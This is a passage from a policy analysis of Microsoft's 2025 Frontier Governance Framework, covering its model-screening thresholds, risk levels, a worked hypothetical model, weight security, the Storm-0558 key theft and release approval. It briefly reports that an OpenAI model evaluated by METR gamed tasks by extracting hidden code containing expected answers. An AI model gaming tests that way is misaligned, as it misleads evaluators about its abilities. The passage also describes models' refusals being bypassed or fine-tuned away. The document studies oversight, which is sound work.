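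Microsoft's reason for involving governments is persuasive: testing whether a model helps with weapons takes national security expertise that companies don't have. But the announcement does not commit Microsoft to having every frontier model tested, or to waiting for the results before release. Microsoft's July 2023 pledge of outside red teaming before release was stronger on this point.

The External Red Team Alliance, or EXTRA, followed in July 2026. Through it, according to Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, the company has given unrestricted gifts to 18 university labs on six continents and is building a network of specialists who can join its red-teaming operations. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, linked the programme to the Frontier Governance Framework's combination of internal governance and outside expertise.

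The gifts made through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative are small. Emily Tseng's lab at the University of Washington received $25,000 (Pistorius, 2026), as did NYU's Alignment Research Group, which studies longer-term concerns about highly capable AI (NYU, 2026). If every lab received that much, the total would be $450,000.

Microsoft's gifts to the labs support independent research on AI safety. Because the money is unrestricted, Microsoft can't use it to direct the research, and the labs don't have to test Microsoft's products. The specialist network matters more to whether outsiders examine Microsoft's own systems, and its value will depend on how much access the specialists get.

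### Ordinary harms and catastrophic capabilities

Ordinary security flaws and social harms appear to take up most of the red team's time. Its paper divides operations into those two categories and gives no separate figure for catastrophic risks. None of the paper's five case studies tests whether a model can help make a weapon. The scam operation comes closest to a capability in the framework, harmful manipulation, which Microsoft began tracking in 2026.

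The team does some work on dangerous capabilities. In 2024 it adopted two outside tools for cybersecurity exercises, Inspect and Vivaria, which researchers use to test what AI agents can do. But in January 2025 Bullwinkel and colleagues still listed as an open question how to probe for persuasion, deception and replication. Microsoft published the framework, which tracks advanced autonomy, a month later.

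This division of effort is reasonable for a company with so many products, few of which contain a new frontier model. But the number of operations is therefore a poor measure of how well Microsoft tests for catastrophic risks. A red team usually tries to get past a product's safeguards, whereas the framework also requires elicitation, a deliberate effort to find out the most a model can do. The two kinds of results matter most together. For example, if a model could give real help with a nerve agent and a user could get around its refusals by putting the request in an image, those refusals would offer little protection.

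## The 2025 framework: how a model is screened and rated

Microsoft examines models in two stages under the first version of its Frontier Governance Framework, dated 8 February 2025. It first screens its most advanced models with general benchmarks. If a model stands out, testers check it for three dangerous capabilities (help with mass-casualty weapons, help with cyberattacks, and advanced autonomy) and rate it low, medium, high or critical on each. Models rated low or medium can go ahead under the company's ordinary responsible AI rules, while those rated high or critical need further review and safeguards before release.

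### Which models Microsoft screens

A model enters the first stage if it meets any of three conditions:

- the team building it is optimising it for frontier capabilities;
- Microsoft otherwise expects that it may have them;
- its pre-training took more than 10^26 FLOP.

The first two conditions depend on judgement, while the third compares the model's compute with a set figure. The third is a useful backstop, because a team can't keep a very large model out of the process by understating its aims. A smaller model trained very efficiently would enter the process only if someone expected it to do well. Microsoft planned to revisit the compute figure over time.

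Microsoft defines "frontier capabilities" in a footnote. A model has them if it makes a significant jump beyond the existing frontier in one of six general capabilities, or if it goes beyond the frontier in most of them. The six are:

- general reasoning;
- scientific and mathematical reasoning;
- long-context reasoning, which means working with very long documents or conversations;
- spatial understanding and awareness;
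- autonomy, planning and the use of tools;
- advanced software engineering.

Microsoft does not specify whose models make up the existing frontier. The natural reading is the best models from any developer.

### The first screen

In the first stage, the leading indicator assessment, Microsoft tests the model on benchmarks for the six general capabilities, which it regards as precursors of the dangerous ones. For example, a model is unlikely to write good malware if it can't write good software.

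Microsoft has three rules for choosing a benchmark. The best existing models should typically score below 70 per cent, so that a better model can score noticeably higher. The benchmark should measure an advanced capability such as mathematical reasoning, not an application such as predicting financial markets. It also needs enough prompts to even out the randomness in a model's answers.

Microsoft runs the screen during pre-training, when pre-training is complete, and before deployment. The early screens let Microsoft pause and add safeguards if a model is improving unexpectedly fast. Microsoft then repeats the screen at least every six months, because fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) and better tools can make an existing model more capable.

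### The deeper assessment

Any model that shows frontier capabilities goes on to the deeper capability assessment, which has three parts.

The first is evaluation, in which testers attack the model and measure it systematically to find out whether it has a tracked capability at the high or critical level. They record the method, the results and any doubts about the method's validity. Outside experts take part "as appropriate".

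In the second part, elicitation, testers may fine-tune the model on the dangerous task, search for the prompts that work best, connect it to tools or have several copies work together. Microsoft wants them to account for the resources of the attacker they have in mind. A government's hackers could spend months adapting a stolen model, while a lone amateur might only type questions into a chatbot. Testers who skipped this step could badly underestimate what the model does for a determined user.

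The third part is what Microsoft calls a holistic risk assessment. Assessors combine the test results with factors outside the model, such as institutions that make an attack harder. They also consider how much the model adds to what people can already do with existing tools, including open-weight (freely downloadable) models.

Microsoft calls the resulting rating a "pre-mitigation" score, even though assessors consider possible system-level safeguards when they assign it. If they assume that a filter will stop most questions about weapons, a dangerous model could be rated medium before anyone has tested the filter.

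Microsoft repeats the deeper assessment at least every six months too. The levels are as follows:

| Level | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Offensive cyber operations | Advanced autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Doesn't answer, or gives only information that is already public | Helps collect public information about threats but can't meaningfully plan or carry out an attack | Does a few basic tasks, such as software tasks that take a person under an hour |
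| Medium | Gives someone with a relevant PhD some help in developing a known threat | Helps an unskilled attacker with simple phishing or similar deception by partly automating steps such as planning, but not execution | Does harder tasks, such as a few hours of software work, but needs a person when complex errors arise or conditions change |
| High | Meaningfully helps a PhD-level expert develop and deliver a novel threat, or someone with a general technical education develop and deliver a known one | Meaningfully helps an attacker of low to medium skill carry out highly disruptive or destructive attacks, for instance by finding unknown flaws or writing complex malware | Does a range of general tasks worth several days of human work and handles complex errors, or does nearly all coding tasks as well as an expert |
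| Critical | Meaningfully helps an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or makes it much easier for an unskilled person to develop and deliver a known one | Meaningfully helps an unskilled attacker find and exploit major flaws, or lets a well-funded expert use new and effective methods against well-defended targets | Automates all of AI research and development at a fraction of the cost of human labour, and greatly speeds it up |

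Read literally, the definition of the low level for weapons covers a model that refuses every question about nerve agents, even if it is capable of answering them. Elicitation matters because testers who fine-tune away the refusals would uncover that capability.

### An invented model from trigger to rating

Suppose Microsoft trains a model called Cedar, with 1.2 trillion parameters, on 20 trillion tokens. Training it takes 1.44 × 10^26 FLOP by the standard rule of thumb, so Cedar has to go through the first screen regardless of what its team expects of it.

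Microsoft uses one benchmark of 200 questions for each general capability. It treats a lead of more than ten percentage points as a significant jump, since chance alone could easily produce a smaller gap between two equally good models. (Both numbers are invented, because the framework contains neither.) The scores, in per cent, are:

| Capability | Best existing model | Cedar after pre-training | Cedar before release |
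|---|---|---|---|
| General reasoning | 62 | 48 | 60 |
| Science and mathematics | 55 | 41 | 58 |
| Long context | 66 | 57 | 64 |
| Spatial understanding | 48 | 40 | 47 |
| Autonomy, planning and tools | 51 | 22 | 57 |
| Software engineering | 58 | 39 | 71 |

After pre-training, Cedar is behind on all six capabilities, but further training improves it a great deal. Before release it leads in three of the six, which is not a majority. It still needs a deeper assessment because its lead in software engineering is 13 points. Cedar is flagged late, when the product teams are probably already preparing for the launch.

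For the cyber rating, testers with little security experience attempt 20 attack exercises on simulated networks. Several of the exercises involve shutting down a simulated water plant through previously unknown flaws. With ordinary prompts, Cedar helps the testers complete three exercises. After engineers fine-tune it and connect it to hacking tools, the number rises to 12. Similar testers using the best tools already available complete five. The assessors decide that seven more successes than with existing tools is a meaningful uplift and rate Cedar high.

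In the weapons test, 90 science graduates try to plan the production of a harmless substance that stands in for a known agent. Four of the 30 who have only the web succeed, compared with eight of the 30 with an open-weight model and nine of the 30 with Cedar. Microsoft compares new models with what people can already download, and Cedar adds only one success over the open-weight model. The assessors therefore find no meaningful uplift for the graduates, even though Cedar more than doubles the number of successes with the web alone. In a separate test, Cedar saves PhD-level experts some time on a known threat, which makes its rating medium.

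Cedar also completes most four-hour software tasks but usually gets stuck on two-day ones without a person's help, so its autonomy rating is medium. Its high cyber rating is enough to require further review.

If Cedar had scored 66 in software engineering instead of 71, its lead would have been eight points, and Microsoft would not have had to run the cyber exercises, even though Cedar might have done just as well on them.

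### Models that only match the frontier

The definition of frontier capabilities has a larger gap. Suppose a competitor releases a model as good as Cedar, and Microsoft then builds Birch, which has the same scores. Birch is not ahead of the frontier in anything, so under the footnote it has no frontier capabilities and needs no deeper assessment, even though Microsoft has just rated Cedar high for cyberattacks.

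This could easily happen, because the frontier moves quickly. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures, which put the newer model 5.2 points higher on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional assignments. A model that leads at one screen may only match its competitors at the next. The six-monthly repeats have the same weakness, because a released model triggers a deeper assessment only if it improves faster than its competitors.

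Microsoft's emphasis on proportion and marginal risk is a reasonable answer. If attackers can already use an equally capable model, Birch gives them little that is new, and Microsoft's specialists can better spend their time on models that would add more. This reasoning holds when the earlier model is open-weight, but not when its developer limits who can use it or has trained it to refuse dangerous requests, because Birch could then be the first model this capable that attackers can actually use.

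The framework's second stage is also a better place to consider marginal risk, because assessors there compare the model's help with a specific attack to the help already available. The footnote relies on a cruder comparison of general benchmarks, made before anyone has tested for the danger. Microsoft was free to assess a model like Birch anyway, but the rule should have covered models that equal the frontier as well as those that exceed it. Microsoft dropped the footnote in its 2026 revision.

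### Benchmarks that stop measuring

The 70 per cent rule is sensible. If the best existing model scores 97 per cent, a much better one can gain only three points, too few to show a jump. But models now reach such high scores very quickly. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI claimed 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how efficiently a model learns to solve unfamiliar puzzles.

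A test of longer tasks reached its limits almost as fast. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of software tasks that AI models can complete. METR (2026) introduced a revised set of tasks in January. In early March, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, considered the set nearly saturated in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In May, METR warned readers of its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that results above 16 hours were unreliable.

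Microsoft prepared for this by not naming any benchmarks, which lets it replace them without rewriting the framework. It also planned to discuss improvements to the framework every six months. This flexibility is necessary, but it has drawbacks. Each time Microsoft changes a benchmark, it has to test the leading models on the new one to locate the frontier. And because outsiders don't know which benchmarks Microsoft uses, they can't tell whether a model should have gone on to the second stage.

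ARC-AGI-3 scores also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a specialised harness whose design only OpenAI had. It scored 62.7 per cent with the benchmark's neutral harness, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. ARC-AGI-3 fails Microsoft's 70 per cent rule by the first score and passes by the second. A model screened with a plain harness could similarly look 37 points weaker than it is.

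Microsoft requires a concerted effort at elicitation only in the second stage, which a model reaches only by doing well in the first. A model that needs good tools to show its ability could therefore fail to reach the stage where testers would provide them. Some elicitation in the first stage would reduce this risk with little extra work. The six-monthly repeats partly compensate for the lack of it, since Microsoft intends them to account for improvements in tools.

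### General tests for specific dangers

None of the six general capabilities is about pathogens, explosives or breaking into networks. Software engineering is fairly close to hacking, but scientific reasoning is further from making a weapon, which also depends on practical laboratory skill and obtaining materials.

General benchmarks probably work best for general-purpose models, which tend to improve at many things together, and are much less suitable for specialised ones. A mid-sized model that Microsoft trained mostly on virology papers and laboratory protocols could rank far behind the frontier on all six benchmarks and still help someone grow a dangerous virus. It might not enter the first screen, since Microsoft would not have optimised it for frontier capabilities and its training would take far less than 10^26 FLOP. Only the older Sensitive Uses review would then cover it, and that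 review does not test for uplift.

The available measurements give reason for caution about proxies. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) started from the premise that AI capabilities vary greatly between types of task, so it examined areas beyond software, such as self-driving. Microsoft acknowledged in its April 2025 report to the G7 scheme that many widely used benchmarks translate poorly to real-world settings.

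Microsoft defended general benchmarks as the most useful early indicator available at the time, and intended to test for the dangerous capabilities more directly as evaluations matured. It also wanted to avoid burdensome testing of the many models its teams build for speed and efficiency. That is a good reason not to put every small model through a trial with 90 graduates, but a weaker reason to skip a short quiz on virology or network security, which would take little more effort than the benchmarks Microsoft already runs. Such a quiz would produce false alarms, since a model can know facts about viruses without being able to grow one, but the purpose of a first screen is to identify which models deserve a closer look.

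### Between medium and high

The line between medium and high matters most because it determines whether a model can go ahead under the ordinary rules. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve developers' policies, calls such a line a capability threshold, the point at which a capability would pose severe risk and require new safeguards.

Microsoft's descriptions of the medium and high levels leave gaps between them. For weapons, medium covers "some assistance" to an expert with a known threat, and high covers "meaningful uplift" to an expert with a novel one. A model that gives an expert a great deal of help with a known threat, such as an existing nerve agent, falls in between. So does one that gives a science graduate a little help with the same agent. For cyberattacks, medium stops at planning and high begins with highly disruptive attacks, so a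 model that runs an ordinary phishing campaign from start to finish falls between them. For autonomy, medium means a few hours of work and high means several days, so a task that takes one full day fits neither level.

The framework's wording is also open to interpretation. It sets no threshold for meaningful uplift, so Cedar's assessors had to decide whether 12 successes against five was enough. The autonomy levels do mention task lengths, but Microsoft doesn't specify how often a model must succeed, so it's unclear whether a model that finishes a three-day task once in ten attempts counts as able to do it.

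Microsoft chose qualitative thresholds because the science of assessing frontier risks was young and models and their contexts differ. A fixed number can do harm if the test behind it is poor, whereas qualitative thresholds let assessors respond to what they find. If Microsoft had set the cyber threshold at 60 per cent on some benchmark in 2025, developers might have trained their models past it within a year, or testers might have discovered that half the questions were faulty.

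Pressure can also influence them. Because Cedar was flagged late, assessors had to choose between medium and high in the weeks before a launch, when a high rating would be most inconvenient. Microsoft could have kept the qualitative levels and still required assessors to write down, before each test, what result would count as high. For Cedar, they could have written a rule such as "at least twice as many successes as with existing tools, in exercises that include critical infrastructure". Each rule would apply to only one assessment, so Microsoft could improve it for the next. Without something like this, the framework does not easily meet the Seoul requirement that people should be able to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold.

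Comparing a model with existing tools also creates a problem that builds over time. Each new open-weight model raises the baseline, so a later model can give attackers more help than Cedar and still get a lower rating. This is fair to the later model's developer, who isn't responsible for what others have released. But if every developer reasons this way, many small increases in the help available to attackers can add up to a large one without any model receiving a high rating. Assessors could avoid this by also reporting uplift over a fixed baseline, such as the web alone. In Cedar's weapons test, that comparison would have been nine successes with Cedar against four with the web alone.

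### The autonomy levels and the models of 2026

The autonomy levels are the easiest to compare with evidence from other developers' models, because Microsoft describes them partly by how long the work takes a person. METR also measures tasks this way. Human experts attempt each task, and METR usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. It then fits a curve that predicts how likely a model is to succeed at tasks of different lengths. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time. The horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, and AI models usually finish them several times faster than people do.

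When Microsoft published the framework, the leading models were around the top of its low level. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's method, gives a horizon of around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, which METR added to its tracker in April 2025. By March 2026, Cotra was reporting a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, or from most of a working day to more than eight working days, so it covers both Microsoft's medium and high levels.

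Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The figure is third-hand but fits the trend.

OpenAI's records of its own work are less impressive. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete real research tasks on their own. The rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours.

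| Source | Models | Result | Microsoft's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* | o3 | About 110 minutes at 50 per cent success | Between low and medium |
| Cotra | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours at 50 per cent success | Medium or high |
| Faisal | GPT-6 Astra and others | About a working week | High, if the model also handles complex errors and general tasks |
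| OpenAI | OpenAI's agents, October 2026 | 35 per cent success on tasks of four to eight hours | Medium |

The results differ because METR's original tasks have clear instructions and answers a computer can mark, while real work is messier and often depends on knowing the project. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using internal data from OpenAI and Google, that METR's horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing. METR's November update supports part of this. It included tasks that require judgement, such as designing a new AI evaluation, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

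Even the software results can be hard to interpret. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts. Microsoft's 2025 framework has no rule for scoring such attempts. Finding the hidden code takes some skill, and an assessor could reasonably count it toward the model's cyber rating but not its autonomy rating.

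An assessor using Microsoft's wording could defend either medium or high for the best models of late 2026. The case for medium is that METR's longest time horizons come mainly from software tasks, while the high level requires a range of general tasks. A model can also reach high through coding alone, but only with expert performance on nearly all coding tasks, and OpenAI's agents succeeded only 25 per cent of the time at writing code for the systems that run its models. The case for high is that elicitation is supposed to reveal the most a model can do, and a model that can complete a week of software work is already far beyond "a few hours". High seems the better rating for a policy meant to give early warning, but the framework doesn't require it.

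Leading models could also move through the levels quickly. METR estimated that time horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, going from one hour, the top of the low level, to 16 hours, or two working days, would take four doublings, or about 17 months. In the six months between Microsoft's repeat assessments, the leading models' time horizons would grow by a factor of about 2.6.

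AI is still some way from Microsoft's Critical level, which requires it to automate all of AI research and development. OpenAI still describes people as central to its research. In November 2026 METR concluded that AI development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The finding is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

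A doubling could fairly count as "majorly accelerating" research, which is half of Microsoft's description of critical. The other half, full automation, is much harder to meet and arguably the wrong requirement. A model that made research five times faster but still needed a few people to choose the experiments would be rated only high, and Microsoft would not have to give it the framework's strictest security.

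## The 2025 framework: safeguards, security and the decision to release

Under the 2025 framework, Microsoft can still release a model rated high or critical, but it must protect the model's weights more strongly, add safeguards against misuse and rate the model again. If the second rating is low or medium, senior executives or their delegates decide whether to release the model. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it can't reduce a risk enough.

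### Safeguards and the second rating

Cedar, the invented model with a high rating for cyberattacks, would probably need all four of the safety measures Microsoft gives as examples. Engineers would train it to refuse to give harmful help with cyberattacks. They would write documentation for anyone building a product on it, including a summary of the test results and the remaining risks. After release, Microsoft would watch for abuse and take reports of problems from staff, customers and outsiders. It might also run automated checks on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that some models write out before they answer.

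The fourth measure is a staged release, in which a group of trusted users tries the model before everyone else. This is stricter than the Bing preview, which admitted people from a public waitlist. But Microsoft promises a staged release only "as appropriate", so Cedar's team could argue that it didn't need one.

Microsoft then rates the model again. Suppose that with the safeguards in place, novices using Cedar complete six of the 20 attack exercises, down from 12 and barely more than the five that similar testers completed with existing tools. The assessors could reasonably lower the cyber rating to medium, and Cedar could go forward for approval. If the rating stayed high, the engineers would have to add more safeguards and try again.

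The lower rating describes Cedar together with its safeguards. The model can still do what it did before, and how easily someone can make it do so depends on their access:

- A chatbot user has to get past the refusals and filters without the monitoring team noticing.
- A business customer who can fine-tune Cedar may weaken its refusals, deliberately or by accident. Microsoft can still screen what passes through its cloud.
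- A thief with a copy of the weights can train away the refusals and run Cedar on other computers, where Microsoft's filters and monitoring don't reach. In the thief's hands, Cedar is a high-risk model again.

Using stolen weights is fairly easy. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024), a US research organisation, concluded that a thief would need only computing power and the model's architecture, which the weights might reveal. It estimated that running a frontier model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. By comparison, GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train.

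Microsoft doesn't specify whether testers should fine-tune the model again for the second rating. Doing so could undo the refusals, and Cedar would probably be rated high every time, so presumably they test the version that users will get. That is reasonable for a chatbot on Microsoft's own servers, but it would be the wrong test for a model whose weights Microsoft planned to publish, because anyone could then fine-tune away the refusals, as the thief does. The framework has no separate rule for such a release, although Microsoft does plan to tailor security to how it makes a model available. Assessors could give a separate second rating for each kind of access.

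### How well Microsoft has to protect the weights

Microsoft bases the level of security on the first rating, so Cedar's weights would keep the protection of a high-risk model even after its refusals had lowered the second rating to medium. This is the right design, but it has one weakness. If assessors counted on a filter when they gave the first rating, and so rated Cedar medium, its weights would get only baseline protection, even though a filter does not prevent the weights from being stolen.

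Every model that enters the first screen gets baseline security, which Microsoft calls "robust" but does not describe. Models rated high need protection against most cybercrime groups and against insiders. For the most capable models, only core researchers and the safety and security teams should have access to the weights. Microsoft encrypts the weights and adds several layers of controls in case one fails. Testers, sometimes from outside the company, try to steal the weights as a real attacker would.

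A critical rating calls for "the highest level of security safeguards", but Microsoft acknowledges that some of these still need to mature. They will "likely" include tamper-resistant workstations with extra logging, and physical limits on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Speed limits can work because frontier models are so large. At one megabyte per second, copying two terabytes of weights would take 23 days, which gives the security team time to notice the transfer.

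Microsoft cites RAND's report as a source of best practice but does not adopt the report's five security levels. RAND drew on interviews with about 30 experts and defined each level by the attackers a system could probably withstand. The last column's comparison with Microsoft's levels is approximate.

| RAND's level | Attackers | Some of the measures | Closest level in Microsoft's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
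| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, access logs | Below the baseline, presumably |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews | Perhaps the baseline |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Interfaces that make the weights hard to copy, two independent layers of security | High |
| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups in their standard operations | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers | Critical, judging by the examples |
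| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Completely isolated storage, eight independent layers | None stated |

The security Microsoft requires at its high risk level, SL3, does not promise to keep out a state's hackers. That seems too weak for models that help PhD-level experts develop new weapons, which the high level also covers. A smaller state might want such a model very much, and a state that stole one could lose control of it or pass it on. SL3 is easier to defend for models that mainly help novices, since a capable state gains little from them. Another defence is cost, because RAND found that expense and effort rise steeply from one security level to the next.

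It is also close to what the industry already has. In *Security*, a talk hosted by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, a security specialist estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. The speaker stressed that no company states its level publicly, so this is an informed guess.

SL5 was out of reach in 2024, and RAND thought that achieving it would probably take help from the national security community. Others have since drafted requirements for it in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the organisation's approach to the know-how behind a model, which an employee can give away in a short conversation. Microsoft's examples mostly protect the weights rather than this know-how.

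### The stolen signing key

Microsoft had a serious security failure less than two years before it published the framework. In May and June 2023, hackers broke into the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes how they did it and links the hackers, known as Storm-0558, to the Chinese government. The board was a group of US officials and private-sector experts that investigated major cyber incidents.

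Storm-0558 had obtained a signing key, a secret that Microsoft's systems use to confirm a user's identity. With it, the hackers could issue themselves valid passes to other people's mailboxes. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. But the company replaced such keys by hand, and it stopped doing so in 2021 after the process led to a major outage. It had no alarm for keys that were too old. The key should have opened only consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let it open business and government accounts too. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

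The State Department detected the intrusion through an alert its own staff had written, using a log that came only with a premium licence, and told Microsoft. Microsoft then investigated 46 theories about how the hackers had stolen the key. Nine months later it still didn't know, partly because it lacked the necessary logs.

The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". Other cloud providers had controls that Microsoft lacked. In 2021 Microsoft had let an engineer from a newly acquired company connect a laptop to its network that Storm-0558 had already compromised. In January 2024, while the review was under way, Microsoft disclosed that another group had broken into its corporate email. The US government attributes that group to Russian foreign intelligence. Microsoft later found that the group had also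 accessed some source code.

Like a model's weights, a signing key gives whoever copies it most of what it protects. But a key is tiny, so a thief can take it out of a network unnoticed far more easily than terabytes of weights. Both groups of hackers worked for states, so a similar theft of Cedar's weights would not strictly break Microsoft's promise for high-rated models.

This is little comfort because several of the errors were basic. A criminal gang could also have exploited a key overdue for replacement, a missing alarm and an unchecked laptop. RAND puts secure key management and the logging of sensitive access at SL2, below the level that Microsoft promises for a high-rated model. These errors suggest that Microsoft would have struggled to keep that promise in 2023.

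### Microsoft's repairs since 2023

Microsoft announced its Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme, in November 2023. Beyond this, the Cyber Safety Review Board wanted a public plan with specific timelines, direct oversight by the chief executive and the directors, and less priority for new features until security had substantially improved.

THE Journal's *Microsoft Announces Host of Security Advancements* (2025) reports that the programme had 28 objectives and had taken the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full time for 11 months. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives as having reached their target, three as close and twelve as having made significant progress. If there are still 28 objectives, ten have not made significant progress more than two and a half years after the launch.

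Some of the figures concern the kind of weakness that Storm-0558 exploited. According to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), phishing-resistant sign-in methods now protect 99.97 per cent of the company's user-device combinations. Microsoft has also removed 1.4 million unused apps and added more than 100 ways of detecting intruders in a year. But it blocks only 83 per cent of its software build pipelines from downloading packages from unapproved sources, so the other 17 per cent may still be exposed to tampered code.

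It is harder to tell whether the company's priorities have changed. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* considers the company sincere about doing better, but rejects the claim that the initiative is the largest cybersecurity effort in history, because Microsoft did not stop work on its main software platforms, which it had done for a security drive in 2002. A company can improve its security without halting other work, but the comparison matters because the Cyber Safety Review Board had traced the problem to Microsoft's priorities.

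Microsoft is probably much harder to break into than it was in 2023. However, it chose and measured its security figures itself, and none of them shows how well it protects model weights. The framework already provides for better evidence, because it says testers should try to steal the weights of models with high risk ratings. Microsoft could publish how often they succeeded and how long they took without revealing their methods.

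### The promise to pause

Microsoft promises that if it finds a risk it "cannot sufficiently mitigate", it will pause development and deployment until safeguards improve enough to deal with it. It repeated this promise in its April 2025 report to the G7 scheme and kept it in the 2026 revision.

A model that is still rated high risk with its safeguards in place can't be released anyway, so for an unreleased model the pause mainly adds a halt to development. That is a substantial promise, because someone can steal an unfinished model, and further training can make it more dangerous.

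Microsoft has no test for deciding that it cannot sufficiently reduce a risk. If Cedar's rating stayed at high after three rounds of safeguards, its engineers could still argue that a fourth would work, and development could continue in the meantime. A simple rule, such as a pause after two failed second ratings, would have settled this. Microsoft also doesn't specify who declares a pause, whether it covers the model's successors, or whether customers would lose access to a model already on sale. It doesn't promise to announce a pause, so outsiders might never know that one had begun or ended.

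The lack of a fixed duration is easier to defend. Nobody can predict when a research breakthrough will come, so a three-month pause could end with the danger unchanged. Microsoft could instead have set conditions for resuming work, such as a medium rating that outside testers had confirmed.

The case for a pause is clearest when a model is rated critical and Microsoft can't protect its weights. If the model reliably refuses harmful requests, its second rating could fall to medium even though a foreign intelligence service could still steal it. Microsoft admits that security for such models needs more work, and its promise to pause is broad enough to cover this case. But the framework doesn't explicitly make adequate security a condition for continuing to train the model.

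### Who approves a release

Microsoft's staff send both ratings to the "Executive Officers" responsible for its AI governance, with a recommendation that has to make three points:

1. The safeguards have reduced the model's risk to low or medium.
2. The model's marginal benefits outweigh the remaining risk.
3. The safeguards and documentation allow a secure and trustworthy release.

The officers make the final decision. They must also judge whether staff have tried in good faith to discover everything the model can do. This duty is useful because a low rating means little if the testers didn't try hard.

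The second point is the loosest because Microsoft doesn't say whose benefits count, or how to weigh faster programming for millions of people against a small chance that someone shuts down a water plant. The officers who weigh the benefits and risks also help run the company that would profit from Cedar. The framework doesn't name these officers, but Kevin Scott, who co-leads the Responsible AI Council, was reportedly among those who pressed staff in 2022 to ship OpenAI's models quickly.

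The officers may also delegate the decision, and Microsoft does not limit who can receive it. Read literally, the rule would let a manager in the division that built Cedar approve its release. Delegation makes sense for a routine update to a low-risk model, but it is hard to justify for a model rated high-risk before safeguards, because such decisions should be rare and each could have serious consequences.

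Natasha Crampton, the chief responsible AI officer, reviews changes to the framework's practices before Microsoft adopts them. Her post has no vote on individual models under the framework, though an Executive Officer could delegate a decision to her. Internal auditors and the board of directors also oversee the framework. Auditors could check whether Cedar's testers had recorded their methods and whether the right person had signed off. Microsoft sets no timetable for audits and does not promise to publish the results.

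Employees can report concerns anonymously and with protection from retaliation. A tester who thought colleagues had rated Cedar too low could use these channels to make the disagreement harder to ignore. But the report would still go to Microsoft, and no one outside the company has to agree before a release. Microsoft could not create a regulator by itself, but it could have required an independent expert to endorse the ratings of any model initially rated high or critical. That would have been closer to the outside control it asked governments for in 2023.

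### What Microsoft promises to publish

Microsoft promises to publish information about each model's capabilities, limitations, relevant evaluations and risk classification, but it may leave out details that are commercially sensitive or would help an attacker. Outsiders can check this part of the framework most easily, because they can see whether Microsoft has published a classification.

Microsoft doesn't specify which classification it promises to publish. Cedar has two cyber ratings, and publishing only the medium one would hide how dangerous its weights would be if someone stole them. Companies that build on Cedar should learn more, because their documentation has to summarise the deeper assessment. Microsoft also sets no deadline, so it could publish the classification months after the release.

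A published classification also has to stay accurate, and Microsoft was slow to correct its public account of the stolen key. On 6 September 2023 it wrote in a blog post that Storm-0558 had most probably taken the key from a crash dump, a snapshot of a computer's memory after a failure. Microsoft soon realised that it had no evidence of a crash dump containing the key, and admitted this to the Cyber Safety Review Board in November. It did not correct the post until 12 March 2024, after repeated questions. Microsoft considered the errors "not material", but the Board disagreed because customers who thought the company had found the cause could not properly judge their own risk.

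If Microsoft published a medium rating for Cedar and a later assessment raised it to high, customers would also have to rely on what Microsoft told them. Under the framework, Microsoft adjusts customer documentation "as needed" when it finds a problem, but it has no deadline for telling the public that a classification was wrong.

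## The 2026 revisions of the framework and the Responsible AI Standard

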